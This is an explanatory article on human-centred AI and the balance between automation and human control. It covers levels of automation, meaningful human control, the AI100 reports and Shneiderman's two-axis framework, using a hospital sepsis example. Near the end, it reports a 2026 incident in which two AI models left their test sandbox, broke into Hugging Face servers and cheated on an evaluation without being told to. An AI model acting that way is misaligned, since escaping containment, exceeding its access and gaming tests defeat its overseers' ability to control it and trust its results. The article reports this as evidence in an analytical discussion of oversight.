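# Human-centred AI and the balance between computer autonomy and human control in decision-support systems

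## What are decision support, computer autonomy and human control?

A decision-support system is software that supplies predictions, rankings or recommendations for a decision. Banks use these systems to score loan applicants, courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and hospitals to identify patients whose condition is getting worse. Often a person makes the decision, but sometimes the software does. How much the software should decide on its own is a central concern of human-centred AI, the view that AI should be designed to extend people's abilities and stay under their control.

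Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, likens the rise of this view to the human-centred design movement of the 1980s, which grew in response to engineers designing computers mainly for experts. Xu also explains why AI makes the old problem harder. A lift or a washing machine follows fixed rules and gives predictable output, whereas a system that has learned from data gives uncertain answers, may carry over a bias from the data, and can change its behaviour as it keeps learning. The person in charge of such a system has to judge each answer as well as operate the machine.

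### From a patient's data to a treatment

For example, a hospital ward might use software to monitor patients for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill. The process from patient to treatment would have five steps, and people could intervene at each one.

1. **Data.** The software collects heart rate, temperature and blood results from the patient's record. A nurse who notices an implausible temperature can take it again and correct the entry.
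2. **Prediction.** From these numbers the software computes an estimate, say a 30% chance of sepsis within six hours. A doctor can compare it with the patient in the bed and discount it, for instance because the patient's heart is racing from pain.
3. **Recommendation.** Above a threshold, say 20%, the software suggests a blood test and antibiotics. Here the hospital can intervene long before the patient arrives, because its staff choose the threshold.
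4. **Decision.** Somebody commits the ward to the treatment, or the software does. If a doctor decides, she can refuse or pick a different drug.
5. **Action.** A nurse sets up the drip, or a pump starts. Either can still stop, though nobody can take back the drug that has already gone in.

Some of the most important choices come before all five steps. One is the system's objective, the quantity that its developers build it to maximise or minimise. For the sepsis software, that would probably be the gap between its predictions and the diagnoses in old patient records, which the developers want to minimise. Staff on the ward want fewer patients to be harmed by sepsis, but no database records how many are harmed. The developers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the goal that people care about. Their proxy is the recorded diagnosis, so a past patient whose sepsis nobody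 recognised counts as a patient without sepsis.

The doctor at the bedside cannot see or correct this choice of proxy. That is one reason why *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) includes in human agency both the final say over crucial choices and the power to define the system's goals. The paper argues that people must set those goals and that algorithms must not arrive at them by themselves. A hospital could require a doctor to sign off on every decision and still have left the choice of goal to whoever picked the proxy.

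### Autonomy, and two kinds of control

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently doing a job that a person used to do. Autonomy is harder to define. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two everyday senses of the word. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which a machine works without help. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can clean a room by itself. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control. The Mars rover had little self-directedness because NASA engineers controlled it tightly.

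A system can be highly self-sufficient and still have little freedom to act on its own. The sepsis software, for example, needs no help to produce its score, but it may be unable to start any treatment until a doctor agrees. Arguments about control are mostly about self-directedness, meaning how much a system decides and does without a person's approval or correction.

Whether a system is autonomous also depends on how its task is defined. Johnson and colleagues point out that the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, were fully autonomous at following a given course but might have been unable to fetch groceries. They argue that virtually any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough. Calling a hospital product "autonomous" therefore means little unless the task is specified, such as computing a score, choosing a drug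 or treating a patient.

Human control is people's actual ability to set a system's goals, understand its output, and change, stop or reverse what it does. People can have formal control without this ability. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to sign every sepsis order that its decision-support system recommends. On a quiet afternoon, one doctor opens the chart, finds another cause for the fast heart rate and declines the order. At three in the morning, another doctor has forty alerts waiting and a screen that shows only a percentage and an "accept" button, so she signs all forty orders. Both doctors had formal control, but only the first had actual control, because she had the time and information to refuse. Actual control also requires authority. If doctors must justify each refusal in writing to a manager but can accept with one click, they may seldom use their right to refuse.

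Researchers use the term "meaningful human control" for control that is actual rather than nominal. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013, in a report on autonomy in British weapon systems, and it later spread to AI in general. Their two main requirements are that people understand how the system reaches its decisions and have effective ways to intervene. Following earlier writers, they add that people must have enough time to make an informed choice. In one of their examples, a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion must be able to change it, and the changed result must be the one that takes effect. If the software can overrule her correction, she lacks meaningful control even if the hospital's rules give her the final say.

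This idea rests on a philosophical account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who tied control to moral responsibility. On their view, the process that leads to an action has to respond to reasons, especially strong ones, and the person has to own that process. In the ward, the first condition would mean that the treatment changed if good evidence against the antibiotics turned up. This test is demanding and rather hard to apply. Liu and Xu concede that the concept has no universally accepted definition and that people who agree on the ideal disagree on how to put it into practice. Nobody has settled how much time per alert, or how much explanation, the doctor on the night shift would need. Even a doctor with plenty of both may follow the machine when it is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

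### The ten levels of automation

Many arrangements lie between a ward where the software does nothing and one where it does everything. The best-known attempt to order them came from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles that a person steers from a distance to search the seabed or recover objects. Divers were near their limits of depth and safety, and computers were getting smaller and cheaper, but nobody could yet build a robot to do this work alone. So the practical question was how a person and a computer should share it.

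Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of automation. The condensed version most people know comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) and is roughly as follows.

| Level | The computer | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives no help | does everything |
| 2 | offers a complete set of options | chooses and acts |
| 3 | narrows the options to a few | chooses among the few and acts |
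| 4 | suggests one option | follows the suggestion or does something else |
| 5 | carries out its suggestion after approval | approves or refuses |
| 6 | waits a limited time, then acts | can veto until the time runs out |
| 7 | acts, then always reports | hears about it afterwards |
| 8 | acts, and reports on request | has to ask |
| 9 | acts, and reports only if it determines that it should | may never hear |
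| 10 | decides and acts without regard to the person | has no part |

In the sepsis ward, software at level 3 would show the doctor three suitable antibiotics to choose from. At level 5, it would fill in an order for one of them and send it to the pharmacy when she approved it. At level 6, it would send the order after fifteen minutes unless she cancelled it. At level 7, it would send the order and then notify her.

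The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the one that matters most in a busy hospital, though it looks small in the table. When a doctor is too busy to respond, a level 5 system does nothing and the patient goes untreated. A level 6 system takes her silence as consent, so the patient gets treatment that no person has considered. The level a hospital picks determines which of these mistakes it will make when its staff have no time, and which mistake is worse depends on the illness and the drug.

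Decision support in the ordinary sense falls in the lower half of the scale. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety website, places the decision-support tools that air traffic controllers were then starting to use at levels 2 to 5. It adds that controllers did not yet have the level of automation long familiar from aircraft autopilots.

The scale has had more influence than its inventors planned. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan and Verplank proposed it to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended it as guidance for designers. Sheridan later wrote that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues went back to the original table and found much that the short list leaves out. The table ran to three pages and listed the person's functions beside the computer's,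 with arrows between them. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and a patient's stay in hospital contains hundreds of such steps.

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a ladder. A computer that only fetches the options can still filter them, and if the person has no other way to find out what they are, it is unclear who holds the power. A doctor at level 3 whose screen omits the right antibiotic may have less influence over the treatment than a doctor at level 5 who knows every available drug and can refuse the computer's choice. Johnson and colleagues also point out that level 6 is described as informing the person in plenty of time to stop the computer, yet the table of functions contains no function for stopping it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has since proposed replacing the single scale with two separate axes, one for automation and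 one for human control.

### Four functions, each with its own degree of automation

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the computer has taken over. To provide a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and to what extent, Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The steps in the ward fit this scheme fairly well. Data collection is acquisition, prediction is analysis, recommendation and decision both belong to selection, and the drip carries out the decision.

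Each function can be automated to a different degree. The sepsis software, for example, differs in this way from an ordinary infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate.

| Function | Sepsis software | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: readings flow in from monitors and the laboratory | Low: a nurse types in the rate |
| Analysing it | High: the software computes the risk | Low: staff work out the dose |
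| Selecting a decision | Medium: the software suggests, a doctor decides | None: a doctor decides |
| Carrying it out | None: a nurse gives the drug | High: the pump delivers it for hours |

Which of the two is "more automated" depends on the function. The profile is more useful to a hospital than an overall grade because it shows where problems are likely to arise. Staff should watch for wrong data and wrong estimates with the sepsis software, and with the pump for a wrong setting, which it will keep delivering all night. If the hospital connects the two so that the software's suggestion sets the pump once a doctor approves it, then acquiring information, analysing it and carrying out the decision are all highly automated, and the doctor's approval is the only step that still requires a person. Removing that step would change only one cell of the table, but the system could then change a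 patient's treatment without anyone's approval.

Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity as well as taking it over, but the scheme's four headings do not show those changes. A nurse who no longer takes temperatures by hand also loses a chance to notice that the patient looks grey. Johnson and colleagues similarly argue that the scheme rightly shows that the functions differ but ignores how person and machine depend on each other in performing them. Analysing the sepsis software their way would mean asking at every step what the doctor needs from the computer, such as its reasons and its degree of confidence, and what the computer needs from the doctor, such as a limit on which drugs this patient can have.

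### In, on and out of the loop

A shorter vocabulary has become common in public debate, and it too came from weapons. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty distinguished weapons by what the human operator does. With a person *in* the loop, the weapon acts only when the person sets the action going. With a person *on* the loop, it acts by itself and the person can abort. With the person *out of* the loop, it acts with no human involvement. (In machine learning "human in the loop" often has another sense, that of people helping to build a model, for example by labelling the examples it learns from.)

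On the ten-level scale, levels 2 to 5 keep the doctor in the loop, level 6 puts her on the loop, and level 10 leaves her out of the loop. Levels 7 to 9 are less clear because the computer acts before she can know about it, so her position depends on whether the action can still be undone. For example, she can interrupt a drip that runs for an hour, but she can do nothing about a single injection that has already been given.

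A person on the loop is a supervisor. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides a supervisor's work into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Most of this work takes place before or after an intervention, and a supervisor may wait a long time before needing to intervene. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter in a survey of research needs, observed that automation had been creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

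Engineers learned early that taking over from a machine is a task in itself. In the late 1970s, T. L. Brooks was building SUPERMAN, a control system for a robot arm, at MIT. The operator could halt the arm with a stop button, or take over at once by pulling on the control stick. But the stick and the arm would be in different positions, so the system needed a transitional state to bring them together before the operator could go on. A doctor who cancels the software's treatment plan at hour five has the same problem, but no transitional state to help her. Before she can do better than the software, she has to work out what it has given the patient so far, and why.

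## What did the AI100 study say about human-centred AI?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project in which a panel of researchers reviews the field every five years. In 2021 the panel concluded that the field should not aim for complete autonomy and that AI should work as part of a human community. A new panel published its report on 10 November 2026, after five years in which AI had advanced much further than the previous panel expected.

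### Who writes the reports

In 2008–09 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to AI100's own history, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz found the panel's questions too large for any single study and proposed a programme lasting a century. Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) dates the launch to December of that year. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) now administers the project.

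A Standing Committee oversees the study and frames its questions. Its rotating members come from computer science, sociology, ethics, economics and other fields. Every five years the committee recruits a separate Study Panel of people who build AI systems or study their effects, and this panel writes the report.

| Year | Title | Panel chair | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* | Peter Stone | eight areas of city life |
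| 2021 | *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* | Michael Littman | twelve standing questions, two from workshops |
| 2026 | *AI Goes Mainstream* | Michael Wooldridge | twelve standing questions, two "deep dives" |

The standing questions stay the same so that readers can compare the answers over time. One of them is whether building human knowledge into a system is worthwhile in the long run. In the opening of the 2021 report, which The Science of Where Magazine reprinted, the panel names this repetition as one of two features that set AI100 apart. The other is that the authors are insiders who have worked on AI or its effects for many years.

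AI100 panel members read the research, discuss it and write down what they can agree on, but they run no experiments for the report. Their conclusions about human-centred AI are therefore informed judgements, which are valuable for deciding what the field should aim for. On factual questions, such as whether a doctor with software makes better decisions than either alone, the panel is only as reliable as the studies it cites.

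The 2016 panel saw the field turning towards systems that could collaborate with people. Grosz and Stone write that its members wanted to start conversations about how society might shape and share the technology. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021), Littman described a shift in public conversation from excitement about AI to concern about whether people would use it fairly and ethically.

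### The 2021 panel's argument

The panel's position on human-centred AI is spread across several answers in the 2021 report, because none of its fourteen questions is specifically about the subject. Much of AI research revolves around benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a score. The panel warned that research too closely tuned to benchmarks can lead away from AI that cooperates with people and serves their needs.

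In the sepsis example, a team could test its software on ten thousand old patient records and treat every rise in the score as progress. But this test wouldn't measure whether a tired doctor would read the alert. If the team spent a year making the alert easier to question, its score would stay the same, and a rival that spent the year on accuracy would score higher. Cost probably adds to this bias towards systems that work without people. A benchmark that scored doctor and software together would meet part of the panel's objection, but it would be more expensive because every run would need doctors.

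A benchmark can also stop measuring even the narrow skill it was meant for. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether software can repair faults in real programs, rose from 60% to near 100% in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, released in February 2026, found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and that more than half of the 138 problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

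In its answer about human intelligence, the panel also says that researchers have mostly studied intelligence as something an individual has, whereas people get most things done in groups and rely on knowledge that others hold. A doctor on a hospital ward, for example, relies on a laboratory for blood results and on a pharmacist for drug interactions, and could not do either job herself. If intelligence is collective in this way, a machine's value depends on what it adds to the group, and a machine that beats the doctor in a solo test may still make the ward perform worse if nobody can work with it.

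The argument that intelligence is collective supports cooperation but doesn't settle how much autonomy a machine should have. A group of programs that pass work to each other is also a collective, and it may include no people. The conclusion that machines should work with people needs a further premise, either that mixed groups perform better or that people should keep a part in decisions that affect them regardless of performance. The panel seems to have believed both, but the two premises have not held up equally well since.

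### Augmenting people and acting alone

In discussing the most promising opportunities for AI, the panel distinguished systems that augment people's abilities from systems that act alone. Augmentation is most useful where people and machines have complementary strengths. In the panel's medical example, software searches large amounts of clinical data for possible treatments for a patient and identifies their likely side effects. The clinician then works out with the patient which option suits the patient's life and goals. The clinician may also think of a way the software's designers never considered to reduce a side effect.

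The panel's example of software that acts alone was a program that turns handwritten forms into database entries. Each entry has a right answer, which anybody can check against the form. The best treatment for a patient, however, depends partly on what she is willing to put up with, which no record contains in advance. The panel's distinction therefore depends more on whether the system's designers can write down everything that matters to the outcome than on how difficult the task is.

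The panel supported augmentation but acknowledged several studies in which people working with AI often did no better than the AI alone. A doctor and her software may have complementary strengths and still not work well together, because the doctor has to know when to trust the software and when to trust herself. The panel pointed to growing research on better collaboration and expected opportunities as this work matured. Its support for augmentation in 2021 therefore rested partly on the expected results of research that others had yet to do.

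### Dangers, and fitting a system into an institution

Three of the dangers the 2021 panel described bear directly on human control. The first is that people lose meaningful control over AI systems as these become more capable and more deeply embedded in society's infrastructure. The second is techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can fix a problem whose causes lie elsewhere. The third is that users may swing between mistrusting a system and relying on it too much when its designers don't think enough about them.

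Hospital staff could swing from trusting software too little to trusting it too much. Sepsis software might give so many false alarms in its first month that nurses learn to dismiss them. If the supplier then raised the threshold and the alarms became mostly correct, staff might accept them without checking within a year. Both habits are fairly sensible responses to recent experience, but the first would lead nurses to dismiss a true alarm and the second to act on a false one. Telling them to "use their judgement" would help little unless the software also gave them a way to tell a good alarm from a bad one.

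The panel discussed remedies mainly in its answer on predictions in high-stakes public settings such as courts and social services. It preferred the word "integration" to "deployment", because "deployment" suggests a finished product that an organisation can simply install. In the panel's view, the most successful predictive systems fit into their users' existing practices. Their developers consider from the start how the organisation works, what its staff have incentives to do, and which habits and rules will determine how people respond to a prediction. A system that works in one hospital or county may fail in another for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

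The panel also treated the way an institution defines its problem as part of integration. Suppose a court wants fewer defendants to miss their hearings. If it defines the problem as one of prediction, it will buy software that estimates who is likely to stay away, and judges may then jail the people with high scores. If many defendants miss hearings because they forget the date or have no transport, a text message or a bus ticket may do more good than the prediction. An engineer asked to predict who will not appear can do it perfectly and never learn that the court had another option. A judge who reviews the scores one by one cannot correct the court's definition of the problem, just as the doctor at the bedside cannot correct the sepsis software's proxy.

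The panel concluded that researchers should recognise that complete autonomy is not the eventual goal, which is the view readers most often associate with human-centred AI. It argued that people's strength as a species comes from working together, and that AI should join that effort, with clear communication between the people and the machines that make decisions. The panel would measure the field's success by how far it had empowered all people.

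### What the panel did not claim

The panel accepted software that works by itself, as the example of the handwritten forms shows, so it was not demanding that a person approve every decision. It did not assign systems to levels of automation or say which decisions in a court or hospital need a person. Anyone who wants such a rule has to derive it from the panel's reasons, and different readers will reach different rules.

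Augmentation also differs from control, though the two often appear together in writing about human-centred AI. A navigation app augments a driver's abilities in an unfamiliar city, but the driver may be unable to tell when the route is wrong. Similarly, software that proposes treatments a doctor doesn't know lets her offer patients more but makes the proposals harder for her to check. Human-centred AI is meant to provide both augmentation and control, but a designer who increases one may have to give up some of the other. The 2021 panel wanted both but gave no method for trading them off.

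The panel's phrase "empowering all people" leaves a similar gap, because it gives no way to add up different people's gains and losses. Suppose the sepsis software lets one nurse watch forty beds instead of ten. The hospital's managers can do more with the same budget, but the nurse may feel she has less power because she no longer knows any of her patients. Whether the patients gain depends on how good the software is and on what the hospital does with the money. The phrase does count the effects on patients and the nurse, which a benchmark does not. But until someone has a measure of empowerment, researchers will probably keep reporting the scores they have.

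In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan later went further than the panel, arguing that AI can develop in different directions and that too much research now goes into fully automating human labour at the expense of collaboration. They blame economic incentives and the culture of computer science, though they grant that automation is sometimes clearly good. Their most useful addition to the panel's case is the claim that collaboration poses its own technical problems, which researchers focused on automation often ignore or do not notice. If they are right, improving autonomous systems will not by itself make them good collaborators. They concede that theirs remains a minority position.

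### Which judgements about AI have been overtaken?

The 2021 panel wrote before ChatGPT, and several of its judgements about what AI can do are now out of date. It listed independent mathematical discovery among the open challenges. One of the 2026 panel's takeaways is that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, all fields that people had believed to be beyond its reach (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). According to the 2026 AI Index, several models now match or exceed human baselines in competition mathematics and on PhD-level science questions.

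According to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese press report on the new study, the 2021 panel thought AI was unlikely to develop common-sense reasoning, and large language models have proved the panel wrong. Today's models do answer everyday questions that earlier systems could not. But researchers have never agreed on a single test of common sense, so it is hard to judge whether the forecast was wrong. A model that answers such questions well may still miss something obvious about a patient.

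The larger error was about scaling, the practice of building systems with ever more data and computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announces a talk in which Wooldridge will ask why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would take the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The question is awkward for a study that presents its insider's perspective as a strength, though outsiders would not necessarily have done better. SVVN quotes Wooldridge as saying that nobody foresaw the success of these models or how fast they would spread. The new panel is cautious about the next five years. It finds that scaling is running into limits of data and computing power, and that progress is shifting towards models that use more computation to reason before they answer, but it expects to be surprised again if the current pace continues.

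The argument for augmentation has become weaker where it rests on the complementary strengths of people and computers. In the 2021 medical example, the software searched the data, while the clinician talked to the patient and thought of unusual solutions. A chatbot can now hold that conversation and suggest ways to reduce a side effect. If the clinician's role in the decision depended only on her being better at these tasks, it would shrink as models improved.

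The panel's discussion of whose goals count has held up much better because it doesn't depend on how capable the software is. Even a machine with more medical information about antibiotics than any doctor has no standing to decide that a patient should accept hearing loss for a better chance of survival. Greater capability also doesn't settle whether a court needs better predictions or should provide bus tickets. The panel's remarks on integration have also aged well, since they concern institutions and their staff, who have changed less than the software.

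### From the user's control to the public's

None of the 2026 report's twelve takeaways is about augmentation or a single user's control over a system. The closest is that AI is reshaping billions of lives while the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy it. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the panel asks readers to treat the course of AI as a collective decision rather than as fate. Stanford HAI's page links to a Financial Times article that similarly describes the panel's view that society has to stay in the loop. This means society's control over AI as a whole, which is much broader than human control over a single order for antibiotics.

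Two experiments that the 2026 panel cites also complicate the idea that AI empowers people when it does what they ask. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, researchers let people delegate a task to an AI by giving it a general goal, such as earning more money. Infobae reports that the share of people who behaved honestly fell from 95% to as low as 12%. These people had control in that they set the goal, but a vague goal let them benefit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. Human control over a system's goals protects other people only if someone holds those who set the goals accountable.

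In the other experiment, published in *Science* in 2026, people talked to an AI designed to agree with them. Afterwards they were less willing to resolve their conflicts and more convinced that they were right, but they preferred the agreeable answers. A company that judged its product by user satisfaction would have counted this as a success. By the 2021 panel's standard it is closer to a failure, because the users came away less able to deal with the people around them. The experiment is a small piece of evidence that people can prefer an AI that does not empower them, so a designer who wants to empower users cannot simply measure what they prefer.

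The fear of losing control has also become more concrete. The 2026 panel finds that risks once regarded as science fiction are now emerging. Infobae's example is an incident from July 2026, when two OpenAI models left the isolated environment in which the company was testing them and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. They broke in to cheat on an evaluation, and nobody had told them to do so. The test measured hacking ability with the usual protections turned off, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary product would do this. It does show that a company can fail to control its systems even in a test that it set up on its own computers.

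Changes in employment may affect human control more slowly. The panel cites research by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI already does part of the job, such as programming and customer service. By June 2026, their employment was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. Other evidence shows smaller effects. An Anthropic study found slower hiring of young people in such occupations but no rise in unemployment, and in Denmark there was no effect on earnings or hours. Infobae's journalist worries that if AI does the tasks from which beginners used to learn, firms will lack people with good judgement when their experienced staff retire. This is the journalist's inference, not a finding of the panel, but it points to a weakness in the case for augmentation, since a clinician, for example,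 can correct a treatment plan only if she has learned to make one.

Who should take part in the collective decision is also a delicate matter for AI100, because it was written by experts, whose outlook on AI differs sharply from the public's. According to Pew Research Center figures quoted by Infobae, 56% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. A panel of experts cannot substitute for the public participation it calls for. A hospital could act on that call at a modest scale by giving patients a place on the committee that chooses the sepsis threshold. Patients would then join staff in deciding how many needless courses of antibiotics are worth one case caught early.

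## Can a system be highly automated and still under human control?

On the ten-level scale, more automation always means less human control. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argues that designers can often increase both together. He was already working towards this view in 1997, when he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab at two conferences on user interfaces.

### The debate over software agents

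In excerpts published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at objects on the screen, see the effect within about a tenth of a second and can reverse each step. One of his examples plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. His team at first took some odd lines of dots for a software fault, but clicking on them revealed a series of drug arrests, all from one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person would notice at a glance. He also wanted people to understand and control their software so that they would take responsibility for what they did with it, which he called the central issue of the debate.

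Maes was building software agents, programs that learn a user's interests, take the initiative and keep working while the user does something else. Her main argument was that people with too much to do have to delegate. Twenty years earlier, a typical computer had held only what its one user put there. By 1997 it was connected to the Web, which changed constantly and was too disorderly to lay out on a screen, and many of the new users could not program a video recorder. She compared delegating to an agent with taking a broken-down car to a mechanic. The driver doesn't know exactly how the mechanic will repair the engine and doesn't mind, as long as the car works afterwards.

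Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to good interfaces and said that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and said he could accept software that adapts itself below the surface if users could still predict the results of their actions, just as a driver can predict what pressing the pedal will do while the engine adjusts its fuel mixture. Maes thought they disagreed partly because he had in mind professionals with well-organised data, while she was thinking of untrained people on the Web.

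When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes answered that she had concentrated on tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm. Shneiderman replied that operators who cannot predict an automatic system are likely to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped. Neither had to defend an agent that acts alone where mistakes can do serious harm.

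### Two axes instead of one scale

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, proposed rating every system separately on how much the computer does and how much control people have. Each rating can be low or high, which gives four combinations. He illustrated them with everyday devices and four designs for relieving a patient's pain.

| Automation | Human control | Everyday example | Pain relief |
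|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Mousetrap | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine |
| Low | High | Piano | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose |
| High | Low | Airbag | A machine sets doses from the time of day and sensor readings |
| High | High | Digital camera | The patient squeezes a trigger and software works out a suitable dose |

He thinks designers should aim for both high automation and high control in complicated tasks that nobody fully understands and that vary from case to case, but not in every task. For example, people play the piano because they enjoy mastering it, so automating the playing would defeat the purpose.

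The camera is the best illustration of Shneiderman's point, partly because of an incident at one of the 1997 debates. Alan Wexelblat photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and most of the pictures came out blurred. Wexelblat did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in a small area at the centre of the frame, and it had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and the manufacturer for giving no useful feedback.

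The phone camera in his 2020 paper automates much more, since it also compensates for shaking hands and difficult light. But it shows the picture before the user takes it, and if it focuses on a bush, users who know about the feature can tap the person standing behind the bush to change the focus. Users gained control even though the camera automated more of the work.

The pain-relief designs are harder to classify. With the simple trigger, patients decide when to take a dose, but the device typically blocks another for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. In the more automated version, software chooses the dose and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of devices. Shneiderman rates both designs as high in human control. But the patient has probably lost some control over the dose in the automated version, while the staff have gained some, and a single axis for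 human control doesn't show who has it.

### Too much automation, too much control

Shneiderman also warns of failures at the extremes. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes. Its MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to Shneiderman, the software depended on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, so one fault could give it a false reading. He writes that the designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual override.

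"Excessive automation" is a slightly misleading name for this failure. With a page in the manual, some training and a second sensor, MCAS would have done as much of the flying as before, but the pilots would have had more control. The case therefore supports Shneiderman's claim that automation and human control can vary separately. His brief account does not establish whether informed pilots would have had enough time to recognise the fault and override it.

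Human control is excessive when a machine lets people make a deadly mistake it could have prevented. Shneiderman's remedies include train controls that prevent speeding on curves and ignition locks that require a driver to pass a breath test. In some aircraft, pilots can engage reverse thrust only after a gauge in the landing gear detects the ground. Each device removes an option when hardly anyone would have a good reason to use it.

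Designers can misjudge which options people need. Shneiderman mentions cars that lock their doors too often, which is annoying, but a pain pump that refused a dose to a patient whose condition had suddenly changed would do more harm. To set such a limit well, designers need to know how often people make the mistake it is meant to prevent and how often they have a good reason for an exception, and the two-axis chart doesn't show either.

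### Are the axes independent?

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, describes Shneiderman's axes of automation and human control as independent. If they were, a designer could choose any amount of automation without restricting the amount of control. Airbags are a clear counterexample because they have to open too quickly for a driver to approve it. Shneiderman accepts that airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes leave no time for human intervention, so he asks for careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of the devices in use.

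Liu and Xu give the example of trading software, which can destabilise a market before any trader reacts. The trader's authority over it is then meaningless. Automation and control are therefore separate considerations for a designer, but they are not independent. Where people have time to act, good design can often increase both. As that time shrinks, people first lose the chance to approve an action and then the chance to stop it.

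Shneiderman seems uneasy about how far to take his concession that some systems must act too quickly for human control. In 2020 he included defensive weapons among these systems. Yet in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong.

Researchers also have no agreed way to measure a system's position on either axis. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* rates a spell-checker as low in both automation and control, whereas Shneiderman describes spell checking as carefully designed to preserve the user's control. These assessments may use different criteria, such as how much of the document the software affects and how easily the writer can ignore a suggestion. Shneiderman called for objective measures in 2020. Without them, his chart is useful for discussing a design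 but cannot show that one system is more controllable than another. For cars, he presented high automation with high control as a goal for 2040. He claims that engineers can achieve it, but no one has yet proved this with an actual car.

Some critics question the term "human-centred" itself. Capel and Brereton (2023) mapped the research that uses it and found considerable ambiguity about how to frame, design and evaluate such systems. Bingley, Curtis and colleagues (2023), in *Where is the human in human-centered AI?*, considered it unclear whether the existing principles and practices shift attention from technology to people. If a developer can call almost any convenient product human-centred, buyers can learn little from the label about who controls the product.

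*Problematizing “Empowerment” in HCAI* (2023) makes a more political objection, that writers on human-centred AI present empowerment as something granted from above and assume that users have already given up the choice of refusing AI. The two axes do leave out this choice. A nurse may be able to adjust every setting of a new system without having had any say in whether the ward should use it. *Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human-centered AI* (2025) draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt and similarly recommends more attention to the political side of human life. These objections don't settle whether high automation and high human control can go together.

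### Control without approving every step

A supporter of Shneiderman's framework can answer the objection about speed by pointing out that approval is only one form of control. People can also set a system's goals, limit what it may do, preview its plan and reverse its actions. With a thermostat, for example, the resident sets the goal by choosing a temperature, and the device then switches the heating on and off without further approval.

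One of the agents that Maes described in 1997 shows how goals and limits work together. It sold second-hand goods in an online marketplace called Kasbah. The owner of a music CD could tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9, take up to two months and drop the price only near the end. The agent then negotiated without asking her to approve each offer. Because she had set the terms that mattered to her in advance, her control did not depend on how fast the agent haggled. A firm could similarly cap the total amount its trading software puts at risk, but the cap would need to protect the firm even in unusual market conditions.

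Previews take more of the user's time than limits, because somebody has to look at them before the system acts. A camera shows one picture, which the user can judge immediately. A plan with two hundred steps is harder to judge, and a summary may omit the step that matters. A designer can place the preview at a stage where people have something meaningful to assess, such as the plan for a week of treatment instead of each change in the speed of a drip.

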